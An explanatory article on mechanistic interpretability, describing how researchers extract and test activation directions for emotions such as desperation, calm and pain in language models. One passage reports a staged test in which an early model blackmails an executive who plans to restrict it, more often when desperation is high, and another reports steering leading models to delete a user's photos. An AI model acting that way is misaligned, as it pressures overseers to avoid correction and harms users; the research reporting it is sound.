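# Finding and testing the activation dimensions that carry a psychological-state distinction in a language model

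## What does it mean for activations to carry a psychological state?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. People often use psychological words to describe changes in what it writes. The same model may answer calmly in one conversation and frantically in another, or report in one run that a programming task is impossible and fake a solution in the next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains such behaviour from the network's internal computations. It studies activations, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. In many models, researchers have found activation patterns that accompany calm, fear or desperation in the text. It is harder to establish what such a pattern refers to, which parts of the network produce it, and whether the model's behaviour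 depends on it.

The running example here is calm versus desperation, because the most detailed work so far covers both. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, and derived one pattern for each of 171 emotion words by averaging activations over short stories. The paper uses the term "functional emotions" and stresses that it implies no subjective experience. "State" and "desperate" have the same restricted sense here: they describe a difference in text and choices, and leave open whether a model feels anything.

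### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Two prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues used can illustrate how a transformer works. In one, the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. In the other, the user sits with a cup of tea and watches the rain. Both prompts end with "Assistant:", and the colon is the last token before the reply.

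The model first looks up the colon's embedding, a fixed list of *d* numbers that it learned in training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion extraction on Google's Gemma 2 27B, where *d* is 4,608 and the colon passes through 46 layers. The embedding starts the residual stream, the running vector for that token. Every layer adds two things to it: the output of its attention heads, and then the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Nothing overwrites the vector, so after layer ℓ it is a plain sum:

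h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of transformers on this sum, and much later work on locating states depends on it. (Real models also rescale the vector before each component reads it, a step that the formula leaves out.)

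An attention head computes a query vector for the colon, and a key vector and a value vector for the colon and each earlier token. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies a softmax function to turn them into weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the colon's residual stream. Heads are the only components that move information between tokens. The colon's embedding is the same in both transcripts, so any difference between the eviction and tea transcripts at that position must have come through attention.

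Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained small classifiers to identify the emotion of a Reddit-style message, out of seven options, from the activation at the last token. The classifier for Qwen3-4B scored 14% on the bare embedding, which is chance level. It scored 64% a quarter of the way through the layers and 80% three quarters of the way through. A larger Qwen model supplied the labels, so these scores measure agreement with that model, not with people.

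The MLP processes each token separately. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, computes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its activation by its write vector, a fixed list of *d* numbers, and adds the product to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

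After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary. This step, called the unembedding, gives each possible next token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can put any vector through the unembedding to see which words' scores it raises. When Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their "desperate" vector, the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" rose most, while those of "pleased" and "enjoyed" fell.

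### Why the unit is a direction

The architecture gives no reason to expect desperation to lie in a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as number 1,207. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would produce a model with identical behaviour but different numbers in every coordinate.

A combination of coordinates can separate two states even when no single coordinate does. In a toy case with two coordinates, suppose two desperate prompts give the activations (1, 2) and (3, 4), and two calm prompts give (2, 1) and (4, 3). On the first coordinate, the desperate prompts score 1 and 3 and the calm ones 2 and 4, so no threshold separates them, nor does any threshold on the second. But the second coordinate minus the first is +1 for both desperate prompts and −1 for both calm ones. The direction u = (−0.71,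 0.71), a vector of length 1, represents this combination. The projection of an activation on u is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For (1, 2) that is −0.71 + 1.42 = 0.71. It is also 0.71 for (3, 4), and −0.71 for both calm prompts.

AUROC measures how well a score like this sorts two conditions. It is the share of all pairs of one desperate and one calm prompt in which the desperate prompt scores higher, with ties counted as half. The desperate prompt has the higher projection on u in all four pairs, for an AUROC of 1. It has the higher second coordinate in three of the four, for an AUROC of 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it can be high even when the difference between the conditions is tiny. For u, it would still be 1 if the gap shrank to a thousandth of its size.

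Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The activations (1, 2) and (3, 4) have equal projections on u, but their cosines with u are 0.32 and 0.14 because the second activation is longer.

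To judge whether a cosine between two directions is large enough to mean anything, we can compare it with the typical cosine between two random directions. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d* and a typical coordinate has size 1/√*d*. That is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred, and about 0.015 in Gemma's 4,608, so even a cosine of 0.1 between two emotion directions in Gemma is nearly seven times the chance value. This is a lenient test, though, because real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, and two directions taken from them can easily have a cosine above 0.015 without sharing any psychological content.

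Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, so the space has room for far more than *d* of them with little overlap. Models may exploit this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features, or properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active only rarely, it stored extra features along directions that were not perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition, and it causes interference between features. Five directions spread evenly round a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A nonlinear step can cut such small false readings to zero, and rare features are seldom active at the same time.

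The axes of MLP neurons do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually. A neuron can stand for one concept, but many respond to several things that people see as unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. Superposition would explain this, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even where neurons outnumber features. It also lists concepts that no single direction captures, because they depend on several dimensions at once or on nonlinear combinations. The claim that desperation has a direction at all is therefore an assumption to check in each model.

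### Whose calm, whose desperation?

A state distinction consists of two conditions and a difference in what the model writes or chooses. The eviction and tea prompts are one pair of conditions, but they differ in almost every word. Sofroniew and colleagues also built more closely matched pairs. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, and only the dose changes, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. Late-layer activations at the colon projected more strongly on the "terrified" vector for the larger dose.

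To test behaviour, they used a staged scenario in which an AI office assistant reads company emails revealing that an executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. They wrote six versions and ran each fifty times on an early snapshot of the model, because the final model recognised the test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. Versions that drew more blackmail had higher projections on "desperate" and lower ones on "calm" at the colon just before the model's response. Six versions are few for a correlation, and they may differ in more than desperation, but both halves of the distinction are present.

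The word "desperate" remains ambiguous, and papers use such labels in four ways.

Activations can carry a psychological state in the sense that they represent the emotion of a character in the text. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses only this sense. It analyses the emotion expressed in Reddit comments and explicitly draws no conclusions about emotions that models exhibit. Hollowell's replication also fits this sense. It used stories written by Claude to study a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The 171 emotion vectors still had much the same layout as in Claude. Their main axis of variation, roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, accounted for 26.7% of the variance, against about 27% in the original. Evidently, a model can have a direction for desperation without having an assistant role.

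The label can also refer to the user's emotion, which may differ from the emotion in the reply. When Zhang and Zhong gave Qwen3-4B angry messages with no system prompt, their judge model classed only 18% of the replies as angry. A classifier could still detect the user's emotion from the activations hundreds of tokens into the reply. Some of that signal may come from the reply itself, since soothing words suggest that the user was upset.

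The emotion the assistant expresses can be measured separately from the emotion in the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which a fitting reply would differ in tone from the message, such as a user's cheerful news of having put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotion projections at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the colon before the reply. Projections in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The direction alone does not identify whose emotion it is, so one also has to know which token an activation belongs to and who is speaking there. The direction for the speaker's own emotion was nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and the same held for characters named only "Person 1" and "Person 2". The other party's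 emotion had a different direction, almost perpendicular to the speaker's.

Finally, "desperate" can mean a lasting state of the assistant, one that persists through a conversation even when the text is about something else. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that their emotion representations track whichever emotion is relevant at each token, and that they found no evidence of a persistent state held in ongoing activity. To look for one, they trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotion or talked about something else. It did far better than chance on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form that this method doesn't detect, such as information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

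### Three senses of "carry"

To say that an activation, neuron or head carries the difference between calm and desperate can mean three things, which call for different evidence.

In the weakest sense, activations carry a state if it is decodable, meaning that a probe, usually a linear classifier, can read it from them with an AUROC well above 0.5 on examples it has not seen. This is easy to achieve in a transformer because information stays in the residual stream until some component cancels it. A probe may therefore read desperation at layer 31 even if layer 31 contributed nothing to it. Some of the signal is present even before the first layer. Hollowell found that the unpleasant-to-pleasant axis correlated at 0.48 with human ratings in Gemma's token embeddings, which don't yet reflect context.

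A component writes the state if it adds to the residual stream's projection on the state's direction. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so its projection on a direction u is also a sum, with one term per component. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and its write vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the desperate direction, it adds 0.6 to the projection at that token. This figure is exact when the neuron writes, but a later component may cancel the contribution by writing the opposite.

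The state is used if changing the component changes behaviour. Researchers test this by adding a multiple of the direction (steering), removing it (ablation), or copying in activations from another run (patching). A model may not use a state that can be decoded from its activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a signal in a Gemma model for whether a gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper. A linear readout recovered the signal on new prompts, but steering along the same direction did not reliably alter the model's risky choices. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where the broader concept above a given one was often readable but the directions for it only weakly controlled the next word.

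A successful intervention shows that changing a part changes the behaviour, but it leaves open what operation the part performs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. They also cite earlier work in which researchers disabled attention heads and later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. A weak effect from disabling a part may therefore understate what that part does in the intact model.

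Similar directions can meet different standards in different models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering along the "desperate" and "calm" directions changed how often the model blackmailed, so the model uses the state. Hollowell's replication in Gemma 2 27B included no interventions, so it supports only the claim that emotion is decodable.

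## How is a candidate direction found?

The usual way to find a direction for desperation is to collect many texts that depict it and many that depict something else, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. In the earlier toy case with two coordinates, the desperate prompts average (2, 3) and the calm ones (3, 2), so the difference in means is (−1, 1). Dividing it by its length, √2, gives the unit vector (−0.71, 0.71), the direction that separated the two conditions there. In general:

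v = μ_desperate − μ_calm

u = v / ‖v‖

Here each μ is the mean activation at one layer over all the texts in a condition, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Normalising helps us compare layers, because activations grow with depth. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured an average residual-stream length of about 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31.

Calculating a candidate direction is easy. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts, tokens and layer, and in finding out afterwards what the vector tracks.

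### Two hundred thousand stories

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the texts itself. They requested 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing of 171 emotion words with 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The topics included a tenant receiving an eviction notice and a neighbour wanting to install a fence. The prompt named the emotion, but the stories could not use that word or its direct synonyms. They had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced again carries his games console to a pawn shop. In one "calm" story, a man learns that the party for his promotion has been cancelled and continues working on his reports.

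The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so most of the effect of topic cancels when one mean is subtracted from another. If all the desperate stories were about eviction and all the calm ones about tea, the difference in means would also contain much of the difference between those topics. The ban on the emotion word likewise prevents the vector from simply reflecting the presence of "desperate" in the text. The difference still includes details that tend to accompany an emotion, such as shaking hands, which are much more likely in a desperate character than a calm one.

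The researchers then recorded the residual stream at each layer and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onwards. For a story of T tokens, that gives

a = (h_50 + h_51 + … + h_T) / (T − 49)

The mean of these averages over an emotion's 1,200 stories is μ_e, and the emotion vector is

v_e = μ_e − (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_171) / 171

The "desperate" vector therefore describes how desperate stories differ from emotional stories in general. Features that all the stories share, such as being short fiction by Claude, cancel out. Subtracting the "calm" vector from the "desperate" vector also cancels the overall mean, leaving μ_desperate − μ_calm. This difference includes the whole distance from agitated to placid, while the "desperate" vector alone probably includes only part of it.

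### Which tokens and which layer?

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging dilutes the effects of individual words, but it also dilutes the emotion, since no story is equally emotional throughout. When they projected the stories onto the finished vectors, the projections were highest where the text expressed the emotion or let a reader infer it, whereas a vector for style or genre would have been more evenly active.

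The alternative is to record the activation at a single token, such as the colon before the assistant's reply. This suits studies of what the model is about to write, but it gives only one activation per text and makes the direction specific to one text format.

They chose a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Judging by their comparisons, a direction from an early layer would track emotional words, while one from a late layer would track the emotion that the context implies. In early layers, the projections at the emotion word were similar whether the user was feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. By the late layers, the projection for the negated version had dropped to near zero. In another pair of prompts, a user says that married life has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the projections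 for the two prompts differed mainly at the adjective. In late layers, the difference lasted through the description of the party and was very pronounced at the colon.

Within the later part of a model, the exact choice of layer may hardly matter. In Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, Hollowell found that the cosines between the 171 vectors formed almost the same pattern at every layer from 27 to 34. But two thirds of the way through is not a general rule, so a layer that works in one model has to be checked again in the next. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction on two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and compared the main axis of variation with human ratings of pleasantness, which psychologists call valence. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, the correlation was near zero until about layer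 18 and passed 0.6 at layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, it peaked by layer 16 and collapsed around layer 18, well before the two-thirds point at layer 28. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar through the collapse, so valence had probably moved off the main axis but was still present.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

Projections on the raw vectors sometimes shifted for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated neutral dialogues in which a person asks for facts, code or instructions and an AI supplies them, with no feeling on either side and no pleasantries such as "Great question!". They then applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on these dialogues. This method finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, then the axis at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining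 variation, and so on. They took as many of these components as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector. If the components are the unit vectors p_1 to p_K, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v · p_1) p_1 − … − (v · p_K) p_K

For example, if v is (3, 4) and the only component projected out is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 4). The squared length falls by 36%, from 25 to 16. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell's version of this step removed 18% of the variance in the raw emotion vectors.

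The projection removes directions along which unemotional text varies a lot because they can't be specific to emotion, but such a direction may still be part of an emotion. For example, requests for help vary in urgency even when nobody expresses a feeling. If urgency is among the leading neutral components, the projection removes it from the "desperate" vector, where it arguably belongs. Principal component analysis ranks directions only by variance, so a high-ranking direction isn't necessarily a nuisance, and the 50% cut-off is a convention.

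The procedure can also miss confounds. Trembling hands and pounding hearts rarely come up in neutral dialogues, such as those about spreadsheets, so the leading neutral components are unlikely to represent these physical signs, which then stay in the emotion vectors.

The cleaning has made little difference so far. In Claude it smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuation, and the qualitative findings were the same without it. In Gemma 2 27B it raised the main axis's correlation with human valence ratings from 0.68 to 0.72. Researchers can easily report results with and without cleaning, and a result that appears only after cleaning deserves suspicion.

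### Testing the vectors on new text

A difference in means yields a vector even for two random sets of stories, so extracting a vector doesn't show that it carries the intended distinction. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested their vectors on material outside the story set.

They first searched a large collection of web documents, other published text and chat logs for the passages with the highest projections onto each vector, and found that these passages illustrated the matching emotion. This test covers only the highest projections, and a vector that does well there can still be unreliable on ordinary text.

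The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of fourteen years died that morning, and in another, a coworker won a promotion with the user's project. The activations at the colon before the reply generally had a high cosine similarity with the vector for the intended emotion. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve prompts, including one in which someone is trying to break into the user's home. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of the sympathetic reply to come.

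Projecting each vector through the unembedding linked most vectors to fitting words. The "calm" vector raised the scores of "relax" and "enjoyed" and lowered the score of "desperate". The prompt had banned each emotion's own word from its stories, so these links had to come from how the stories depicted the emotion.

The most convincing test changed the dose in the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", which can turn the message from routine to alarming while nearly every other token stays the same. Projections on the emotion vectors varied with the dose, whereas a vector that depended on emotional vocabulary would have given the same reading each time. In the matched Tylenol prompts described earlier, the early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit, so the late-layer gap must have come from combining the number with the rest of the sentence.

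The layout of the vectors is weaker evidence. Across 45 emotion words with human ratings, the main axis correlated at 0.81 with valence and the second axis at 0.66 with arousal (how activated or intense an emotion is). Sofroniew and colleagues call this unsurprising and treat it as a sanity check, since a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure. Hollowell's results for Gemma support this view. Averaging only the fixed token embeddings of the same stories gave "afraid" and "scared" vectors with a cosine of 0.96, against 0.99 at layer 31, so much of the layout is available from word choice alone. Arousal was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 at layer 31.

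### What open-weight models reproduced

Anthropic released neither the code nor the stories, so replications have had to recreate both. Hollowell generated 205,200 stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 300 of them, and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Van der Ben and colleagues used far fewer stories, nine per emotion, but ran each of their two models on stories written by both. This let them separate the effect of which model processed a story from the effect of which model wrote it.

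| Model studied | Stories written by | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Sofroniew and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Hollowell |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 | van der Ben and colleagues |
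| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | van der Ben and colleagues |

The figures for the two small models are the best over all layers, which biases them upward, and they rest on a different set of human ratings. Still, valence was found in every model. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used a different method, analysing the distances between emotion representations in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They similarly found that the representations were organised by valence and arousal.

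The arousal result is less reliable than the table suggests. Hollowell matched the original figure almost exactly but declined to call it replicated, because the result depended on having all 171 emotions. With random subsets of 27, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions in three other models, had found no single arousal axis. In the two small models, the choice of story writer affected arousal more than the choice of reader. The second axis of a set of emotion vectors is evidently unreliable. A "calm" vector can exist without that axis, but calm and desperation differ in arousal as well as valence, so poor arousal cues in the stories could weaken the contrast between them.

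The vocabulary readout also worked on Gemma 2 27B, though the results were noisier. The top tokens for "desperate" included "desperate", "desperation" and "afford", but also a Japanese word for "gentle".

Hollowell also examined where in a passage each vector is most active. Over 47,274 documents, 90 of the 171 vectors had their highest projection on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions did this even more often, 66% of the time, so part of the effect is a general feature of extreme projections. The numerals were mostly digits in placeholders for people's names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", and eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit. Among the top documents, 148 contained the emotion's own word, but the peak fell on that word in only nine. Articles about this kind of work often highlight the tokens with the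 highest projections, but those tokens don't reliably mark the emotion.

The results for "desperate" were worse. Most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content, and one came from a patent for a combustion engine. The peaks fell on contractions such as "couldn't" and on citation markers. The same few passages kept coming up for the fear vectors, which Hollowell describes as behaving like a single racing-heart detector. One might expect this, since the stories had to convey fear without naming it.

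Still, each of the 171 vectors had a higher average projection on its own stories than on ordinary text, by at least one standard deviation and typically by two. This comparison favours the vectors because they were derived from those stories, but most of them also picked out emotional passages in new text. The average projection over a passage is a better guide than the highest projection on a single token.

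### Why a probe's largest weights mislead

Instead of subtracting averages, one can train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Training adjusts the weights until the sum separates the two conditions. The coordinates with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that carry the state, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about brain recordings, but their argument applies to any linear classifier.

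Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

x1 = s + n

x2 = n

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x1 = s + n and x2 = n. The state s is +1 for desperate texts and −1 for calm ones. The noise n stands for everything else about the text, averages zero, and is independent of s. If n is 3, a desperate text gives (4, 3) and a calm one gives (2, 3). The best probe is x1 − x2, which always equals s because subtracting x2 cancels the noise. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x2 gets as much weight as x1, even though x2 alone holds no information about s.

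The difference in means is instead (2, 0), because the noise averages zero in both conditions, so desperate texts average (1, 0) and calm texts average (−1, 0). This direction correctly singles out x1, but it is a poorer detector than the probe because a projection on it still contains the noise. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, x1 alone has an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 1 for the probe.

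A linear classifier can even give the larger weight to a coordinate that does not differ between the conditions. Haufe and colleagues constructed another example in which two conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

They call the probe's weights a filter, and the direction along which the data change with the signal a pattern. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is

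a = Σw / var(w · x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and var(w · x) is the variance of the probe's output. In the two-coordinate example, with noise variance σ², Σ has the rows (1 + σ², σ²) and (σ², σ²). Multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the output's variance is 1. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the same direction as the difference in means. Filters can be read as patterns only when the coordinates are uncorrelated. In a residual stream that is unlikely, since every neuron and head writes to many coordinates at once.

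Measurements in language models agree with this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether an activation from step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run without such reasoning, a task unrelated to emotion. The pattern and the difference in means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The probe weights were more than 70 degrees from the pattern, with median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 in the two models. The weights were also less stable. When the researchers retrained each probe on different subsets of the questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

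So a probe is better for detecting desperation, and the difference in means is better for describing where it shows up. Neither identifies the coordinates the model's behaviour depends on. A later layer could recover s as the probe does, by subtracting x2 from x1. Disabling x2 would then disrupt the computation, even though x2 holds no information about the state.

The difference in means also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. Suppose a third coordinate counts exclamation marks, and the desperate stories average three more of them than the calm ones. The difference in means becomes (2, 0, 3), and its largest entry measures the difference in punctuation.

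## Does the direction track the state or something that accompanies it?

Desperate and calm texts can differ in more than their exclamation marks. Desperate characters are usually more agitated and unhappier than calm ones, and stories about them may be longer, mention the body more or use "I" more often. If the model represents these properties, the "desperate" direction includes some of each. The direction could then separate the two sets of texts perfectly even if most of it had nothing to do with desperation.

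To a first approximation, an activation is a constant plus a sum of properties, each with its own direction:

h = c + s·a + n·b + t·e + …

Here s is how much of the state a text contains, n is how negative the text is and t how threatening, and a, b and e are the corresponding directions. The difference in means between two sets is then

v = Δs·a + Δn·b + Δt·e + …

where Δ is the difference between a property's averages in the two sets. A property drops out of v when its averages match. Researchers therefore use matched controls, which are texts that share a rival property with the target texts but lack the state itself.

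Even prompts that differ very little can contain a confound. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-it choose a number from 1 to 3 to earn points. Some prompts attached pain to choosing 3, and others attached pleasure to choosing 2. Probes separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 1.00 from the first layers on, but they could do that by detecting the word "pain" or "pleasure". The researchers also acknowledge that they scored each probe on the prompts they had fitted it to. A baseline that used only word counts reached 0.74. This is surprisingly low, because those two words are enough to sort the prompts perfectly, so the probes' higher score is weak evidence that they found more than a word.

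### A pain direction in 25 models

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg used a much fuller set of controls in *The Pain Axis* (2026). They looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. They define pain broadly enough to include grief and humiliation, but distinguish it from fear, sadness and negative valence in general. The distinction matters because they report that steering along the direction makes some models choose to delete a user's photos, and they interpret this as an effect of pain in particular.

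Their core dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as exclusion), moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls. The researchers later added more sets to test the finished direction.

| Control sentences | Shared with pain | Rival reading | Used in extraction? |
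|---|---|---|---|
| Fear: threat without harm | Aversiveness | It tracks threat | Yes |
| Anger and disgust | Negative emotion | It tracks any bad feeling | Yes |
| Bad states of the world, such as taxes | Things going badly | It tracks bad news | Yes |
| Harmless sensations, such as a weighted blanket | The body | It tracks bodily words | Yes |
| Neutral statements, such as "The train enters the station" | Being a short statement | It tracks the sentence format | Yes |
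| Intense positive experiences | Arousal | It tracks intensity | No |
| Injuries that cause no pain | Injury | It tracks damage | No |
| Low mood without injury | Sadness | It tracks sadness | No |

If the direction tracked bodily words, for example, the weighted-blanket sentences would project on it as strongly as sentences about physical pain.

The researchers wrote two versions of the dataset, each in the first and third person. The template version uses a rigid frame with matched verbs and length, and changes only one or two key words between categories. Length and syntax therefore don't differ between categories, but the key words are very prominent. The free version uses natural wording, so a direction that works on it can't depend on the template.

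Every sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon. They subtracted the mean activation for the control sentences from the mean for the pain sentences, then projected out the principal components that explained half the variance among the controls. The emotion vectors described earlier were cleaned in a similar way, but with components from unemotional dialogues. The controls here include fear and anger, so the cleaning can also remove part of what pain has in common with those emotions.

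They chose a layer by five-fold cross-validation, building the direction from four fifths of the sentences, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until each fifth had been the test set. Held-out AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the models on the free sentences, with a median of 0.98, and from 0.85 to 0.94 on the templates. The final directions, built from all 200 sentences, scored only slightly higher on those same sentences, so overfitting contributed little. Small models did about as well as large ones. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones, which suggests that models learn the direction in pretraining.

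Much of this separation is available from the words alone. Tagliabue and colleagues applied the same method to four sets of static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Averaging these vectors over each sentence gave held-out AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on the free sentences. The directions from the free-sentence and template versions of the dataset had an average cosine of 0.61 in the language models, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 in the embeddings. The language models' agreement across wordings is better evidence for a pain direction than their high AUROC.

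### Injury without pain

Most of the physical-pain sentences presumably describe an injury, and the other kinds of pain involve some harm. To separate harm from pain, the researchers wrote 100 "numb" sentences in each grammatical person. These describe situations that would normally hurt but state that the person feels no pain. They should score the same as the other controls on a direction that tracks only felt pain, and the same as the pain sentences on one that tracks injury.

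In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls. On a scale standardised within each model, pain sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9 and numb sentences about −0.4 to +0.3. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that injury is a minor confound. When they averaged over all tokens, the numb scores moved closer to the other controls. They suggest that the model may not have fully processed the negation by the final token.

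The comparison probably overstates the gap between pain and numbness, because the pain figure covers only first-person sentences while the numb figure averages first- and third-person ones. Third-person pain sentences scored far lower than first-person ones, averaging −0.07 against +0.84. If the direction tracked injury alone, with the same difference between first and third person, the numb set would average about +0.4. The observed numb scores are lower than that, but in some models only slightly.

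It is also unclear what raises the numb sentences above the other controls. It could be the injury, or the mention of pain even though the sentences say there is none. When the models continued the numb sentences, they tended to write "nothing", but "pain" was still about 50 times more probable than after ordinary control sentences. Sentences that describe an injury without mentioning pain, such as one about a surgeon stitching a cut under anaesthetic, would help separate these explanations.

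### What pain shares with fear and sadness

The pain direction turned out to be nearly perpendicular to the fear direction, with an average cosine of only 0.12 for the free-sentence version. This is less informative than it sounds, because the choice of controls largely determines the result. Suppose that each sentence either has a property or lacks it, and that every property has the same strength:

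| Property | Average in pain sentences | Average in the five controls | Difference from the five controls | Difference from neutral sentences alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative valence | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Threat | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bodily sensation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

All five pain categories are negative, but so are three of the five controls, so most of the valence cancels. One control category is about threats and none of the pain categories are, so the pain direction points slightly away from threat. If the fear direction is an equal mixture of negative valence and threat, and the four properties have perpendicular directions, the cosine between the fear and pain directions is 0.13 when pain is measured against all five controls and 0.50 when it is measured against neutral sentences alone.

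The real directions changed in the same way. When Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt them all against neutral sentences in 23 of the 25 models, the cosine between pain and fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58, and the cosine between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. About 59% of the rebuilt pain direction's squared length therefore lies along the negative-emotion direction, compared with about 4% for the original. The vocabulary readout also fits the toy calculation, because the original pain direction lowered the scores of words including "fear" and "concern" as well as "calm" and "relaxed".

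So pain shares a large component with other negative states, and the near-perpendicular result describes what is left after the controls have removed most of that component. The free-sentence and template directions still agree, so the remainder is not just noise. But a projection on the original direction measures how much more a text resembles pain than it resembles the average control, so a low projection doesn't mean the text is free of negative feeling.

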